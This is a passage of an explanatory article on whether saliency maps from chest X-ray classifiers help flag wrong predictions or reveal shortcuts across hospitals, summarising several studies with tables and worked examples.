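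They also found that maps matched the outlines better when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Their procedure probably produced part of this correlation, because it blanked the map whenever the predicted probability was below a cut-off. The overlap was then zero, no matter where the map would have been bright.

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 520 of the Stanford findings with two networks of their own. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map hit the finding in 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the vision transformer, while radiologists hit it in 88.8%. The convolutional network's hit rate ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH to 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi. The heart is large and always in about the same place, so a map that highlighted the same central spot on every film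 would also score well on enlarged hearts.

Hit rates cannot show whether maps reveal false alarms, because a false alarm has no real finding to outline. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment, which compares the thorax's share of the attribution with its share of the image.

### Right and wrong flags at three hospitals

The team trained both networks, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on NIH films. They tested them on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. Each network made one decision per finding on each film, with eight findings for the Stanford films and twelve for the rest, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

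Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were absent according to the labels, so a warning system had many errors to catch. But the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps looked much the same for right and wrong flags. The median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both groups at all three hospitals, and fewer than 3% of the maps scored below 1, the value for a uniform map. The transformer's maps were closer to uniform, with medians of 0.98 to 1.21.

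The researchers then compared enrichment with the model's confidence, which they measured as the distance between the log odds and the threshold. Each AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Network and hospital | AUC of confidence | AUC of enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
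| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The last column comes from an error detector that combines confidence with the agreement between the model's predictions for a film and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted this detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and tested it on the other half and at the two outside hospitals. The largest gain in AUC from adding enrichment was 0.0076, for findings that the transformer had not flagged at Stanford. The confidence intervals for the gains extended no higher than 0.011.

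Confidence was only a modest guide to errors, but a better one than the maps. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### Why a confident false alarm can have a convincing map

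For many convolutional networks, the class activation map and the score are two summaries of the same numbers. The last convolutional layer produces K channels, each a grid of H by W cells. Let A_k(u, v) be the value of channel k in cell (u, v). The network averages each channel over the grid, multiplies each average by a weight w_k and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} A_k(u, v)

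The class activation map uses the same weights but skips the averaging, so its value in each cell is

M(u, v) = Σ_k w_k A_k(u, v)

Adding up the map over all cells gives

Σ_{u,v} M(u, v) = Σ_k w_k Σ_{u,v} A_k(u, v) = HW × (z − b)

The map's total is therefore the class score minus its bias, multiplied by the number of cells, or HW(z − b). *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which introduced these maps, uses a sum instead of an average, so its map totals z − b.

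Suppose a network has a grid of four cells and two channels. One channel detects haze and has a weight of 2, and the other detects clear lung and has a weight of −1. The bias is −3.

| Cell | Haze | Clear lung | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The log odds are −3 + 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2, a probability of 88%. The map's average is 5, which equals 2 − (−3). The prediction is right if the haze is pneumonia and wrong if it is a patch of collapsed lung that produces the same channel values, but the score and the map are identical in both cases.

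In networks of this design, Grad-CAM is the same map with the negative values removed and the rest divided by HW. The identity therefore holds only for the full class activation map. In the Grad-CAM version of this example, the positive cells add up to 24 before the division instead of 20. Expected gradients has a similar property called completeness. If the references stay the same, the sum of its signed attributions differs from the log odds by the same amount for every film. So a doctor who has the score learns nothing more from the total of the full class activation map or of the expected gradients map.

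The map shows where the evidence lies, which the score does not. Moving the haze in the example to cells at the image border would leave the score unchanged but lower the enrichment. For flagged findings, Chapagai and colleagues measured rank correlations between enrichment and confidence of at most 0.15 in absolute value, so enrichment did not simply duplicate the score. But the location had little to do with correctness, because the evidence for a confident false alarm usually lies in the chest too.

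In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) computed 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three networks on films from VinDr-CXR, the Hanoi collection, and compared the maps with boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. When a network predicted the wrong disease on an abnormal film, its map often highlighted a real abnormality. Overall, the attribution on the abnormal areas exceeded a calculated chance level by 9.8%. A doctor who saw a real abnormality in the highlighted place might find the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

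Maps for correct predictions were not concentrated inside the boxes either. The best score for the share of attribution inside the boxes was 0.153. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap with the boxes is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. Their study used one collection and explained only the class that the network ranked highest, which left out collapsed lungs and two other important findings. One of the three networks, DenseNet-121, narrowly failed the weight randomisation test, so its maps are less reliable.

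### How the relation reversed between hospitals

For the convolutional network, enrichment made the error detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so enrichment had a small negative weight in the detector (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, and the weight became +0.348 when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector there.

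A different mix of findings can cause such a reversal even if the maps contain no information about errors. Suppose the enrichment is 1.9 for every enlarged-heart flag and 1.4 for every hazy-lung flag, whether the flag is right or wrong. Each of two hospitals has 100 flags of each kind.

| Hospital | Heart flags that are right | Haze flags that are right | AUC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.38 |
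| B | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Within either finding, enrichment predicts whether a flag is correct no better than guessing. When the two findings are pooled, high enrichment seems to indicate a correct flag at hospital B, because the heart flags are more reliable there, and an incorrect one at hospital A, because they are less reliable.

Chapagai and colleagues also calculated the AUC of enrichment separately for each finding. The convolutional network's median was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so most of the difference between the pooled values, 0.484 and 0.618, probably comes from which findings the network flagged and how often each was wrong. Label quality may also contribute. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label, but the NIH labels come from automatic searches of radiology reports, so some of the "wrong" flags there are probably real findings that the labels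 missed.

The direction changed with LIME and expected gradients as well as with Grad-CAM. The team computed these additional maps for flagged findings on up to 500 films per hospital. For the convolutional network, the AUC of enrichment rose from 0.454 at the NIH to 0.556 in Hanoi with expected gradients, and from 0.496 to 0.600 with LIME.

The expected gradients maps used 50 random NIH films as references and 100 samples each, which is few for an image of 102,400 pixels. Sampling noise may therefore have pulled the enrichment towards 1 and made right and wrong flags harder to separate. The noise did not dominate the maps, however, since their enrichment had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.79 with that of Grad-CAM, which involves no sampling. All three hospitals' maps used the NIH references, so the Hanoi maps compare each film with films from another hospital, many of them taken from the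 other direction. Differences between the hospitals may have affected the Hanoi maps.

For flagged findings, adding enrichment did not clearly improve the convolutional network's AUC, even after refitting with local labels in Hanoi. The change was +0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to +0.024.

### Findings that the model missed

Maps can also be computed for findings that the model did not flag. For these, the convolutional network's enrichment was informative, but in the opposite direction from what a doctor might expect. Missed findings had more concentrated maps than findings that were truly absent, and the AUC of enrichment for identifying correct decisions was only 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi.

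Chapagai and colleagues interpret these as near misses, in which the network found evidence in the chest but not enough to reach the threshold. Confidence already captures most of this, because the log odds of a near miss are close to the threshold. Enrichment improved the AUC only after the team refitted the detector with labels from the new hospital. The gains were 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi.

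Zain and colleagues found similar cases. They call a miss "attentive" if the map highlights the abnormality and "blind" if it doesn't. For one of their networks, a transformer, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. In the attentive misses, the network's response to the abnormality was apparently too weak, or another finding outweighed it.

Changing the threshold may be a better remedy for such misses than displaying a map. With the NIH threshold, Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network detected 42.4% of the films with fluid in the lung tissue at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford films well, with an AUC of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have recovered many of the missed cases while adding some false alarms. The team recommends using labelled films from a new hospital first to retune thresholds and confidence scores,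 and only then for map-based checks.

### Training a model to keep its maps inside a mask

If a good saliency map indicated a sound model, training a network to keep its attribution on the relevant anatomy should improve its performance at other hospitals. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially assumed this was true and tested it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

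They built two tasks with a known shortcut. In the first, the network had to recognise enlarged hearts on films from the NIH and a Spanish hospital, and the shortcut was the film's source. In training, 90% of the positive films came from Spain, but in testing 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a circle that excluded the outer part of the image. In the second task, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was the projection (AP or PA). The masks were radiologists' boxes around the disease. The relation between projection and pneumonia was also reversed in testing.

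The study compared an ordinary network with five ways of using the masks:

- Shuffled background trains the network on films in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal features for the full film and for the shuffled version.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these two sets of features apart, while the first network learns to prevent it.
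- GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class outputs.
- Right for the Right Reasons also penalises gradients outside the mask, but uses the sum of the log probabilities.

The table gives each network's AUC on the test films and the overlap (IoU) between its integrated gradients maps and the masks, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
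|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Several methods reduced the harm from the shortcut. On the pneumonia task, the ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 shows that it had learned to rely on the projection, whose link to pneumonia was reversed in testing. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but its maps overlapped less with the disease than the ordinary network's did. GradMask improved the overlap but did no better than guessing. On the heart task, the network with the best AUC had a much lower overlap than ActDiff or GradMask. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relation between AUC and overlap on real X-rays, but they found a strong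 one on artificial images of crosses, where the shortcut was a box in the corner.

The overlap scores need a comparison with chance. The study highlighted as many pixels as the mask contained. If the mask covers a share m of the image, a random map would therefore have an expected overlap of about

m² / (2m − m²) = m / (2 − m)

For a box that covers a tenth of the film, this is 0.05, the same as the ordinary network's score on pneumonia. If the boxes were about that size, none of the networks' maps located the disease much better than chance, and there was little variation in map quality to compare with generalisation. The heart result is less affected by this problem, but a circle around the chest is a crude standard, and earlier experiments showed that networks can also recognise the hospital from the lungs.

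The masks could also make predictions worse. On data without the shortcut, the ordinary network scored 0.93 for hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. No method improved on these scores by more than 0.01, and ActDiff scored 0.63 and 0.60. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and extreme differences between the training and test data, so a relation between where the map is centred and whether the prediction is right might still exist under milder conditions.

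In a later study, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 networks on the Hanoi collection, most of them with a penalty for Grad-CAM attribution outside radiologists' boxes. A stronger penalty put a larger share of the total attribution inside the boxes, but the median accuracy stayed about the same and the mean fell slightly. The share of each map's brightest half that lay inside the boxes also fell, even though the penalty was meant to increase it.

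Faruqui and Dubey did not test their networks at another hospital, so the study can't show whether the penalty removed any shortcuts. The penalty also makes map quality harder to use as evidence. Once developers have trained a model to produce maps that fit the boxes, a good fit may result from the penalty and be a poor guide to what else the model relies on.

### Checking one prediction and auditing a whole model

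The three-hospital study tested only whether maps help a doctor tell if the prediction for one patient is wrong. A map that fails at this could still help an auditor check whether the model relies on a shortcut across many patients.

A shortcut produces right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model flags pneumonia whenever it finds a metal token, and a faithful map highlights the token each time. At the training hospital, 90% of these flags are right, compared with 60% of the flags on films without a token, so a highlighted token suggests that the prediction is probably correct. At a new hospital, where the token has nothing to do with pneumonia, perhaps 20% of the token flags are right, so a highlighted token suggests that the prediction is probably wrong. The map reveals the shortcut equally well at both hospitals, but an error detector fitted at the first would fail at the second.

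The reversal that Chapagai and colleagues observed is not evidence of such a shortcut. The mix of findings explains much of the reversal, and the researchers did not plant a shortcut, edit any films or measure attribution on markers. They also summarised each map as a single number, which would have been a poor way to find a shortcut because attribution on a small marker barely changes the enrichment of a region as large as the thorax.

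An auditor can also combine many maps. Suppose that attribution on the border is a tenth of a standard deviation higher in films from one hospital than in films from another. This difference separates individual films from the two hospitals with an AUC of only about 0.53, which is useless as a warning about a single film. With 2,000 independent films from each hospital, though, the average difference is more than three standard errors from zero. In the heart experiment by Viviano and colleagues, maps averaged over many films and ten training runs showed more attribution on the shoulders when the hospital predicted the disease in training. But training on shuffled backgrounds increased that attribution further and still improved performance on the test films, so even an averaged map is only a reason to edit the shoulders and measure the effect.

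Auditors cannot pass a model on high average enrichment alone, because wrong flags in the three-hospital study had it too. They should also compare hospitals one finding at a time, because pooling the findings can hide differences. The convolutional network's median enrichment over all findings was almost the same at Stanford (1.59) as at the NIH (1.60), but it was lower at Stanford for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare. For enlarged hearts, it was 1.94 at the NIH and 1.71 at Stanford. Part of such a difference could come from how the films were framed, so an auditor would need to rule that out before suspecting that the model relies on something outside the chest.
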